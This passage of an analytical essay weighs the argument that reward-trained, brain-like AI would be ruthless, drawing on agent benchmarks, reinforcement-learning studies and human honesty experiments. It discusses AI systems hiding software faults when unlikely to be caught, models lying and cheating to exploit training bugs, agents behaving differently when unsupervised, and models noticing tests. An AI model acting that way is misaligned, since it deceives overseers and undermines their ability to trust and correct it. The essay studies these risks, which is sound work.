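drugging: 0.99 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.95

The penalty has made drugging her look even better by comparison, because the drug's effects are easier to predict than her working day.

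Another remedy is to stay near known data. Dreamer 4 keeps a frozen copy of the policy that learned to imitate human players, and its training penalises departures from that copy. If the agent always takes an action that the copy takes with probability p, the penalty is

ln(1/p)

multiplied by a weight of 0.3. Before weighting, this comes to about 0.7 for an action that the copy takes half the time and about 13.8 for one that it takes once in a million times. Hafner and colleagues use the penalty to keep the agent within the range of reasonable behaviour. They also train the world model on an ordinary sample of play, leaving out the extra recordings they had selected for success, so that it doesn't become too optimistic.

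Such a penalty could prevent extreme plans if the people in the recordings rarely did anything similar. The restraint would come from imitating people, which a brain-like agent would not do by default. The 2023 Dreamer agent learned Minecraft without human data, so it had no human-like policy to stay near. Developers could instead keep an agent close to its own past behaviour, which would make sudden changes less likely but would not make the agent kinder.

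### The MACHIAVELLI games

Pan and colleagues created the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 to measure how agents treat others while pursuing a goal. It has 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the player picks an action from a list, and labels record whether that action involves deceiving, harming or gaining power over other characters. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning agents without ethical guardrails reached the most goals and behaved unethically most often. The language model GPT-4 faced a sharp trade-off between behaving ethically and reaching its goals.

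Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, made a similar comparison on ten of the games. They trained a separate reinforcement learning agent to score points in each game. They also trained versions with an "artificial conscience", a classifier that lowered the value of actions it judged harmful. The language model was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that had no training on the games. In these results, points are a percentage of those available, and the other columns set random play at 100:

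| Player | Points | Power | Ethical violations | Harm to others' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.7 | 164 | 162 | 177 |
| Reinforcement learning with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101 | 104 | 98 |

The language model did much less harm than the agent trained to score points, but it barely played better than chance. Its low harm scores are therefore poor evidence of restraint, and we can infer almost nothing from them about the far more capable models of 2026.

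The reinforcement learning agent's results are more informative. Harm is totaled over a whole game, so an agent that gets further may have more chances to do harm. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because the agent with a conscience earned 93% as many points with little more harm than random play. So most of the extra harm was unnecessary for a good score. The first agent had learned from a reward that gave it no reason to avoid harm.

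The timing of the intervention also mattered. When Mujtaba and colleagues left the original agent unchanged and gave a classifier half the weight in each choice, violations fell to the level of random play, but points fell to 15.6. An agent penalized during training can apparently learn other ways to score points.

This supports Byrnes's view that agents trained only on reward don't become considerate by themselves. But it also shows that a fairly simple penalty can work where people have labelled the harms and the agent can only choose from a list of actions. An agent that could invent its own actions would have more ways to cause harms that the classifier misses. The agents in this study learned a value for each action without an explicit world model, so the results are about learning from reward, not about planning.

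### Plans inside a model-free agent

Bush and colleagues found evidence of internal planning in a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict where the agent would later walk and which way it would push each box. Mapped onto the game board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended its routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed some that would not have worked. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

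They then altered the network's activity to make the agent plan a longer walk than necessary. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the longer path in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For pushing a box along a longer route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the agent acted on the plans they had found. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, another 2025 paper, also describes planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban.

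These findings make the older record somewhat more relevant to brain-like agents, because some of the model-free agents that exploited loopholes may have been planning internally. They also suggest supervisors might be able to read an agent's plans before it acts. But Bush and colleagues knew what to look for on a board of 64 squares. In a comment on his post, Byrnes imagines a brain-like agent whose world model has ten million unlabelled concepts and changes about five times a second. Reading a plan in that model would be much harder, and an automated tool might miss the most important plans.

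### Worlds with little power to gain

Sokoban has no money and no people to deceive, and Dreamer 4's world model covers only what appears on a Minecraft screen, so the fact that such agents haven't tried to take control of anyone isn't evidence of restraint. Their exploitation of loopholes isn't evidence of a drive to dominate either. The Lego arm was indifferent to an intention that its reward left out, and its training included no information that anyone wanted a stack.

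In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small artificial worlds to test for some of the missing problems, such as whether an agent allows people to interrupt it and whether it behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. They judged the agents by a performance measure that the agents could not see. However, a supervisor in these worlds is far simpler than a person whom an agent could persuade, threaten or mislead.

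Krakovna and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a traffic system that is rewarded when its users are satisfied. It could satisfy them by giving good directions or by nudging them to choose destinations that are easier to reach. It could manipulate people like this without seeking power over them, because its reward would be the same whether it met their preferences or changed them.

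## Why do language models behave differently, and does more reinforcement learning change that?

Today's language models mostly treat people decently, and Byrnes accepts that this is usually not an act. He attributes it to the source of their abilities. On his account, a language model does something mainly because a person would have done it in a similar situation, whereas a reinforcement learning agent does something because it has led to reward or because the agent predicts that it will. If he is right, the good behaviour of present models is little evidence of how brain-like agents would behave. That behaviour might also fade as developers train language models more heavily on results.

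### Turning a prediction into an action

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. To write something, it makes the same kind of prediction and outputs one of the likely tokens. The probability that it writes a particular passage is

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × …

This calculation doesn't depend on what the passage will achieve. In the earlier example of the AI that had to report on faulty software, a planner with a penalty of 1 for getting caught hid the fault whenever the chance of discovery was below 15%. A model with only pretraining doesn't weigh the chance of discovery in this way. If 90% of the similar reports in its training text admitted the fault, it will admit the fault in about 90% of its own. It will also copy people who cover things up when they think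 nobody will check.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this step "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that brains have nothing like it. A woman listening to a friend may predict the sound of his next word. To say the word herself, she has to send commands from her brain to her larynx and mouth, and there is no simple way to convert the predicted sound into those commands. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing a person he admires do it, but lose interest after seeing a person he despises do it.

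This is a limit on brains, and engineers could avoid it in a machine. Dreamer 4, for example, learned to copy Minecraft players before it practised in its world model. An agent that got most of its abilities by copying people would not be brain-like in Byrnes's sense, but developers worried about ruthlessness might prefer it.

Imitation also has flaws. Training text includes fiction and raw data, and a model may respond to an unfamiliar situation in a way no person would. Byrnes mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its usual restrictions, and the death threats from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

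### How much ability comes from pretraining?

After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. One kind rewards answers that people, or other AIs, prefer. In another kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If this second kind had supplied most of the abilities of current models, they would already be largely the product of search, and their decent behavior would be evidence against Byrnes's argument.

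He estimates that about 99% of a model's competence comes from imitation. To explain the figure, he gives some partly invented probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

- before any training, 10⁻⁵⁰
- after pretraining, 0.1%
- after training on people's preferences, 1%
- after training with verifiable rewards, 30%

If we count each doubling of the probability as one bit, pretraining contributes log₂(10⁴⁷), or about 156 bits, and the later stages contribute log₂(300), or about 8. By this count, pretraining accounts for 95% of the improvement, a little less than he claims.

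The measure favours pretraining because pretraining starts from a network with random settings, which can't spell. But in practice, the later stages make a large difference. For example, a mathematician would need about 1,000 attempts from the pretrained model to get one correct proof, but only three or four from the finished model. To run a company, an AI would have to succeed far more often than once in a thousand attempts, regardless of how many bits it had gained.

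### Many attempts at the same problem

A more useful test is to let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose a base model, meaning a model with only pretraining, solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning then raises the rate to 90% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model scores 72% and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts, the trained model scores 80% and the base model scores

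1 − 0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 99.9%

The trained model is far more reliable, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

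A model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

They also studied distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model however many attempts each was given. In these experiments, imitation extended what a model could do and reinforcement learning did not, as Byrnes would expect.

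In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) obtained much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without any training or any information about whether answers were right. Their method makes a base model favour passages it already gives a high probability, by raising each probability to the fourth power. A solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. In practice, the program writes a draft, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It usually keeps the new version if the base model gives it a higher probability.

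For one base model with 7 billion parameters, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model with repeated redrafting | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so the programming comparison is a little unfair to the model it produced. Redrafting also generates about nine times as much text as an ordinary answer. Even so, the results support Byrnes, because redrafting searches for answers that are most probable under the base model rather than answers that earn reward, though for problems of this kind they are often the same.

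Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, identified between 5 and 15 types of reasoning step in each trained model, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each type, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that made it take that kind of step. They then had the base model write the solutions and used the trained model to determine when to apply each change.

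They measured how much of the difference between the two models this hybrid made up:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

If the base model scored 40%, the trained model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid would close 75% of the gap between the other two. On average, hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 11% for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new skills.

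However, the hybrid relied heavily on the trained model. Running the trained model alongside the base model revealed where the two differed, and the researchers had fitted the changes to the trained model's choices. Knowing when to use a skill can also be a large part of having it, since a chess player who knows every tactic but never sees when to use one will lose most games.

### Strategies the base model hardly ever finds

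All three papers studied fairly small models, mostly on short problems with definite answers. Later work gives reinforcement learning more credit.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe built an artificial language in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to replace strings of letters with other strings, one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. On the hardest problems, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the length limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

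The base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules. For instance, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", it could go straight from "bae" to "a". It found many such combinations and reused them on later problems. The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

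Results for larger models and for agents are mixed. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model. The range of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts grew early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy with one attempt kept rising. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search for information did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen. The improvement is large, but sixteen attempts are too few to rule out the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, since their base models often needed more than that to catch up.

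*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave the agent 64 attempts at each problem. On questions that required looking up two things and comparing them, reinforcement learning made five problems solvable that had not been, and lost one. Training the agent to imitate expert examples gained five and lost two, so reinforcement learning had little advantage over imitation on these questions. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, the agent gained three problems and lost three.

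Several of these differences may come from the choice of problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only when pretraining had covered the task slightly and the practice problems were at the limit of what the model could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) adds that a model can have every skill a problem requires and still fail to learn how to combine them, because it never happens to produce a complete solution.

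For example, if a model finds a complete solution once in a million attempts and makes 160,000 attempts during training, it has only about a 15% chance of ever succeeding. If it never succeeds, every attempt earns a reward of 0, so it can't learn from the reward. In Qu's experiments, a modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the skills was enough to get reinforcement learning started.

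Byrnes's claim that ability comes "almost entirely" from pretraining therefore looks too strong as a general rule. Reinforcement learning can build strategies that the base model almost never produces. But it builds them from skills the model learned by imitation, although people also invent mostly by combining what they already know. The disagreement is partly about how much new ability such combinations can produce.

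### The results that would confuse Byrnes

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if language models remained decent once reinforcement learning dominated their training. In reply, he named the three results described earlier.

The first was a decent model trained by reinforcement learning alone. None of these studies tried to train a general-purpose model that way. The "zero" in *Ring-Zero* refers to zero RL, in which developers apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model without first training it on worked examples. The base model has still learned from a vast amount of text.

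The second was decent behaviour from a model whose written reasoning had become unrecognisable. The models Karan and Du examined were very different. Reinforcement learning had concentrated their solutions on passages that were already highly probable under the base model.

The third result is an ability that the base model would show with a probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even with the cleverest sampling. The experiment with the artificial language comes closest to this. The base model failed on all 32 of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, or 32,768 attempts in total. That suggests an average success rate below roughly one in 10,000, a limit still far above 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

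Reinforcement learning might still gradually teach a model to find solutions that its base model would almost never produce. If a solution has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time, the probability of the whole solution is 0.01⁵⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is far too low to find by chance. But a model that practised on two-step problems, then four-step problems, then progressively longer ones could eventually solve it, because each stage would prepare it for the next. If that happened, pretraining would no longer explain most of the ability, and the model's behaviour would be much better evidence about agents that learn from results.

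Another commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so papers from 2025 may soon be out of date. But its share of computing power may be a poor measure of how much it changes a model. In his answer about changing his mind, Byrnes says a company could use most of its computing power for reinforcement learning without making the effects of pretraining irrelevant. A model may write thousands of tokens for a single reward, and a reward that only marks the answer right or wrong gives at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. Most of what the model learned from people could therefore survive a lot of reinforcement learning.

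### Can a small amount of training change a model's conduct?

Even if pretraining supplied nearly all of a model's skill, later training could change how the model uses it. If a model hides a fault with 1% probability, raising that probability to 99% takes log₂(99), or about 6.6 bits, by the measure above. That is less than the 8 bits that reinforcement learning added in the proof example. The studies of ability therefore can't show that a model's decency will last.

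Byrnes worries about this too. In a diagram he calls oversimplified, he divides a pretrained model's behaviour into decent behaviour that stays decent, decent behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and behaviour that is incoherent or unpleasant. Training on people's preferences removes most of the unpleasant behaviour, but it can't separate the two decent kinds, because they look the same to the person giving the reward. Suppose those two start at 60% and 3% of behaviour, and training removes the other 37%. They then grow to about 95% and 5%, and the behaviour that stays decent is still twenty times as common as the behaviour that would turn into betrayal.

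Training for correct results can change this ratio. Suppose the ruthless behaviour succeeds slightly more often, so its odds rise by 20% each round. Its share grows from 5% to about 24% after ten rounds and about 66% after twenty. If it has no advantage, its share stays at 5% no matter how long training lasts. Byrnes describes this as a tradeoff in which developers gain competence at the expense of decency. He expects them to improve the tradeoff by fixing faulty training tasks, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate the loss of decency entirely.

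His evidence that there is any downside is fairly thin. He cites reports from heavy users that models trained to reason lie and cheat more than the previous generation did. He also notes that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating, and that models did so. This looks like the pursuit of reward, since the training rewarded that behavior. It doesn't establish that those models would harm people to achieve their goals, just as the robot arm flipping its Lego block didn't establish that it would disregard instructions in general.

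Other bad behaviour has different causes. The Bing chatbot made threats before this kind of training was common, and they brought it no obvious benefit, so it was more likely imitating hostile characters in its training text. Models also commonly make plain errors, which aren't a sign of ruthlessness. In one of Karan and Du's examples, a model trained with reinforcement learning had to pick out the strings that began with a given prefix, but it wrote code that accepted only strings in which the prefix appeared twice.

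Researchers can sometimes tell these causes apart by changing the conditions. If a model stops cheating once its developers fix a bug that rewarded cheating, it was probably pursuing reward. If the base model cheats just as often, imitation is a more likely cause. If the model breaks rules when doing so gains it nothing, it may not have understood the task. These methods don't work well on a model that can tell when it is being tested, and Byrnes has heard that current models sometimes can.

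The artificial language provides a cleaner test of whether rewarding results encourages cheating. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model wasn't penalized for using a false rule if its answer was right. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The model trained by imitation used many false rules, while the one trained by reinforcement learning used few and relied increasingly on valid shortcuts.

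The reason is that reinforcement learning also learned from failures. Suppose a false rule appears in 2 of 4 successful attempts at a problem and in 9 of 12 failed ones. A model that imitates its successes learns to use the rule about half the time. The reinforcement learning method compares the two groups, and its correction is proportional to

2/4 − 9/12 = −0.25

so the rule becomes less common. If the rule had appeared in three quarters of the successes and half of the failures, the correction would have been +0.25, and the model would have learned to cheat.

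This suggests that rewarding results does not always make a model less honest. When dishonest steps usually lead to failure, training on results removes them, even if nobody checks the steps. The danger comes from tasks where dishonesty helps the model succeed, which may become more common as developers move from training models on mathematics to training them on work such as selling products or managing people.

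### A sealed box, opened after centuries

Byrnes doubts that imitated decency would survive in a much more capable language model, mainly because of a thought experiment in which AIs are sealed in a box for thousands of years. He argues that if the AIs had to select their new ideas by results, that selection would slowly displace what they had learned from people.

Byrnes thinks the models could not store centuries of new knowledge in notes, so they would have to keep changing their own weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a model starts with one unit of human text and adds one unit of its own material for each century of discoveries. After 99 centuries, human text would make up 1% of what it has learned from. Byrnes argues that its behavior would then depend almost entirely on the standard it used to select the other 99%.

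The share of human text doesn't settle this by itself. An honest model would presumably write mostly honest material, and learning from that material could keep it honest. Byrnes's argument also depends on selection by results favouring ruthlessness, or at least not stopping it from spreading. In the artificial language, selection by results removed most false steps because they usually failed, but it would keep a deception inside the box that succeeded.

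One commenter replied that developers could continue character training, which teaches a model to be honest and considerate, throughout training so that it never shrinks to a negligible share. The model could also check each proposed change against its existing values before accepting it. The commenter compared this to the way people interpret new experiences through values they already hold, often strengthening those values. People also set smaller goals, learn to achieve them, and often notice when success has taken them away from what they cared about. The commenter thought such a model would more likely than not stay nice, but was less confident about a superintelligence.

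This could work even if character training never removed all of the ruthlessness. Suppose learning from results makes another 1% of the model's behaviour ruthless in each round, and character training corrects 20% of whatever ruthless behaviour there is. If x is the percentage of behaviour that is ruthless, it stops growing when

1 = 0.2x

which is at 5%. Without character training, it would reach 100% after a hundred rounds.

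The 20% correction rate is the weakest assumption, because character training can correct only the ruthless behaviour that it detects, and after a few centuries the models would be working in fields that no human had ever seen. If the rate fell to 2%, the ruthless share would level off at 50%.

Self-checking has a similar problem. A model that has changed a little will judge the next change by its altered values, so small changes could add up without any of them looking wrong. Developers could have an unchanged copy of the original model do the checking, but that copy would know nothing about the new fields and would have to judge plans it could not understand.

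## How often do people act ruthlessly when they could get away with it?

Language models copy people, but people are also evidence about brain-like agents, because they are the only known general intelligences and they learn partly from reward. If learning from reward were enough to make a mind ruthless, most people would cheat, steal or hurt others whenever they would benefit and nobody would find out. Economists and psychologists have been setting up such situations for decades.

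### Giving money to a stranger

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money, and the player decides how much to pass to an anonymous stranger. The stranger can't refuse the offer or retaliate. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, players gave away 28% of the money, though more than a third gave nothing.

How much people give depends heavily on the set-up. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues used a double-blind procedure, in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, and giving fell by about half. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let players identify the recipients and learn something about them, the average gift rose to 52%. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's analysis and found it robust, except that players give significantly less if they can also take money from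 the stranger.

Some of the generosity is therefore probably a response to what players think the experiment is for. If the only choice is whether to give, giving looks like the expected thing to do. But keeping money that someone has just handed you breaks no rule, so the players who gave nothing weren't necessarily ruthless, and whether people lie is a better test.

### Rolling a die in private

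Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi designed an experiment on lying. A participant rolls a die where nobody else can see it, reports the result, and receives more money for some numbers than for others. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they know how often each number should come up in a large group.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. About half were students, and the others included children, bankers and nuns. If the highest payment is $1, an honest group would earn 50 cents each on average, and a group that lied as much as possible would earn $1. The participants earned about 62 cents. The share of the possible gain from lying that they gave up was

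(1 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76

or about three-quarters. In a coin-toss version where only heads pays, this would mean that 62 people out of 100 reported heads. About 50 of them would really have seen heads, so about 12 of the 50 who saw tails would have lied.

Larger payments made almost no difference to how much people lied, even though the maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50. People who reported many times lied less. In almost a dozen of the studies, the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter, and people behaved much the same. Some also lied by less than they could have. In die-roll studies, for example, they reported the second-best number more often than chance would produce.

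Such half-hearted lies suggest that people want to look honest. Abeler and colleagues tested this in new experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the chance of winning from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points.

A false claim to have won looks less suspicious when winning is common. Suppose 20% of losers lie, whatever the odds of winning. If 10% of draws win, 100 people include 10 winners and 18 liars, so 64% of those who claim to have won are lying. If 60% win, there are 60 winners and 8 liars, so only 12% are lying.

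In another test, a computer made the draw and recorded it. A double-blind procedure reassured people that lying would have no consequences for them, but they still lied less than when there was no record. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest. A model reproduced the results well only when it included both a fixed penalty for lying and a penalty that grows with how likely it looks that the person lied.

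The fixed penalty works like the penalty for lying itself in the hidden-fault example. The other penalty, which concerns reputation, gives some support to critics who say that participants in experiments still feel observed. But a ruthless agent would care about its reputation only for what it could gain from it, and in these experiments it could gain nothing. Critics could reply that people bring habits from everyday life, where a bad reputation is harmful. Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people's reports in this kind of experiment correlated well with their cheating outside the laboratory.

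### Lost wallets

A field experiment avoids part of this problem because the participants don't know they are in one. In Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues' *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), research assistants visited 355 cities in 40 countries and handed in 17,303 wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, post offices, museums and police stations. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, then left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent, and most held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45.

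Employees emailed the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Across those countries, the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the increase, because security cameras, the presence of other people and differences in American lost-property laws didn't meaningfully affect it. Employees also returned the cash along with the wallets. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there.

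Concern for the owner explains part of the result. In the same three countries, people were 9.2 percentage points more likely to email about a wallet if it contained a key, which is useful only to the owner. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that this dislike can grow faster than the temptation as the amount of money increases.

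In a sample of 299 people, only 18% correctly predicted that reporting in the United States would rise with the amount of money. On average, they predicted a fall from 73% with no money to 55% with the larger sum. In a sample of 279 leading economists, 29% predicted a rise, but on average they still predicted a slight fall. People may therefore overestimate how ruthless others are, at least in situations like this one.

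The employees in the experiment were at work, and a stranger had just seen them take the wallet. As Scientific American notes, we can't infer from the study what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. Employees sent no email for 49% of the wallets with money, though that doesn't necessarily mean they stole anything.

That last point matters a lot in China, which had the lowest reporting rate of the 40 countries, at 7% for wallets without money. In *Unraveling Controversies Over Civic Honesty Measurement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment there and also went back for the wallets. The email rate was similar to the original, but they recovered about 78% of 496 wallets. Many employees had kept them safe for the owner.

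Yang and colleagues linked this to China's collectivist culture. In *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, the original researchers reply that the link comes from a statistical error. They add that the new experiment confirmed their main result, because employees again sent more emails about wallets with money. Money was missing from about 10% of the recovered wallets that had contained some.

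Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, handed in 660 wallets without money in Beijing and Shanghai. They replaced the email address with a code for WeChat, a messaging app that far more people there use, and recipients reported 59.3% of the wallets. They warn against comparing this directly with the 7% email rate in the original experiment, because the experiments differed in other ways, but a low email rate is poor evidence of dishonesty in a country where few people use email.

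### Money for a stranger's pain

In these studies, the victim of dishonesty loses a little money or is inconvenienced. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would hurt someone for profit. Participants could earn more money by choosing a larger number of painful electric shocks, which would go to them in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

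*Modeling Morality in 3-D* describes how the researchers fitted a model that gave each person one level of aversion to their own pain and another to the stranger's. In a simplified version, a person accepts extra shocks if

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks > 0

where κ is the aversion to harm, between 0 and 1. Suppose a man's κ is 0.2 for his own pain and 1/3 for a stranger's. He then wants at least 25 pence for each shock he receives himself and 50 pence for each one the stranger receives. If the offer is £4 for ten shocks, he takes it for himself but refuses to inflict them on the stranger. A ruthless person's κ for the stranger would be 0, and any payment would be enough.

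Volz and colleagues (2017) confirmed that people give up money to spare others from harm, but found that they were very unwilling to take shocks themselves for someone else's benefit, a pattern they call "egoistically biased altruism". In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity in Multiple Domains*, participants only imagined the money and the shocks. They chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and 37% when the shocks were for themselves. They were more protective of the stranger, but still chose more money for themselves and more pain for the stranger in over half of the trials involving a stranger. That figure depends on how much money was on offer, but it shows that enough money often outweighs concern for others.

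Participants in these studies may also suspect that someone is judging them, though researchers try to limit this. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, for example, assured participants that their choices would be completely anonymous. Participants may still feel observed despite such a promise, and no laboratory can offer a person millions for a serious crime. The experiments are good evidence that most people have some concern for strangers when the stakes are low, but not that this concern would outweigh every temptation.

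### How common is psychopathy?

Averages can hide a ruthless minority. Psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves a lack of empathy and guilt, is the nearest human equivalent to what Byrnes describes. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. The estimate fell to 1.2% when it included only studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which many specialists regard as the best measure.

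Part of the reason is that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so the number of psychopaths depends on where researchers draw the line. If the trait followed a normal distribution, moving the line from 2.26 standard deviations above the average to 1.70 would raise the share of people counted as psychopaths from 1.2% to 4.5%. The instruments also measure different things. A trained rater scores the checklist using an interview and records, while many other measures are self-report questionnaires.

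Neither estimate is a count of ruthless people, because the checklist gives points for impulsiveness and irresponsibility, which would make someone worse at pursuing a goal over many years. A patient, careful person who cared about nobody might score lower than a reckless one. Still, both estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that people are normally ruthless.

### Does power make people worse?

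Most of the participants in these experiments had little power over anyone. The most famous evidence that power corrupts, Philip Zimbardo's 1971 Stanford prison experiment, has held up badly. Students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners, but Thibault Le Texier searched the archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

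Better evidence comes from games played for money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could earn more by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders did this more often if they had more followers or more options to choose from. In a second experiment, with 240 participants, honest people were fairer leaders at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

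In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), however, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people more selfish if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. Together, these results suggest that a moderate amount of power makes some people more selfish. But the sums were modest, and none of the leaders could permanently escape other people's control.

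### What ordinary people have done to outsiders

History is a much stronger objection to the view that people are mostly decent. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships to cross the Atlantic, and the trade depended on sailors, investors and customers who were mostly not psychopaths. If only 1% to 5% of adults are psychopaths, psychopaths alone can't have carried out the conquests and massacres of the past.

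The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) examines Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942, their commander ordered them to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, but said that older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. Only about a dozen did so at first. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

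Browning gives great weight to conformity in explaining why these men killed. He notes that a man who stepped out was leaving the horrible work to his comrades, so loyalty to the group was part of why they continued. Many people who took part in slavery and conquest were likewise devoted to their families, or risked their lives for fellow soldiers.

Caring only about one's own group is different from caring about no one. A psychopath may be equally indifferent to a colleague and a foreigner, while someone who cares only about his own group may be generous to the colleague and cruel to the foreigner. The experiments mostly matched people with anonymous strangers rather than enemies, so they reveal little about how the same people would treat a group they had learned to hate or despise. Cohn and colleagues did find that employees reported more wallets in countries whose cultural values stress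 moral norms that extend beyond one's own group.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes predicts that a brain-like AI would care about no one, not even the people who built and use it, who would be the most natural candidates for its own group. Atrocities committed by ordinary people are therefore not direct evidence for this prediction, but they do show that an agent can have real concern for some people and still be extremely dangerous to others.

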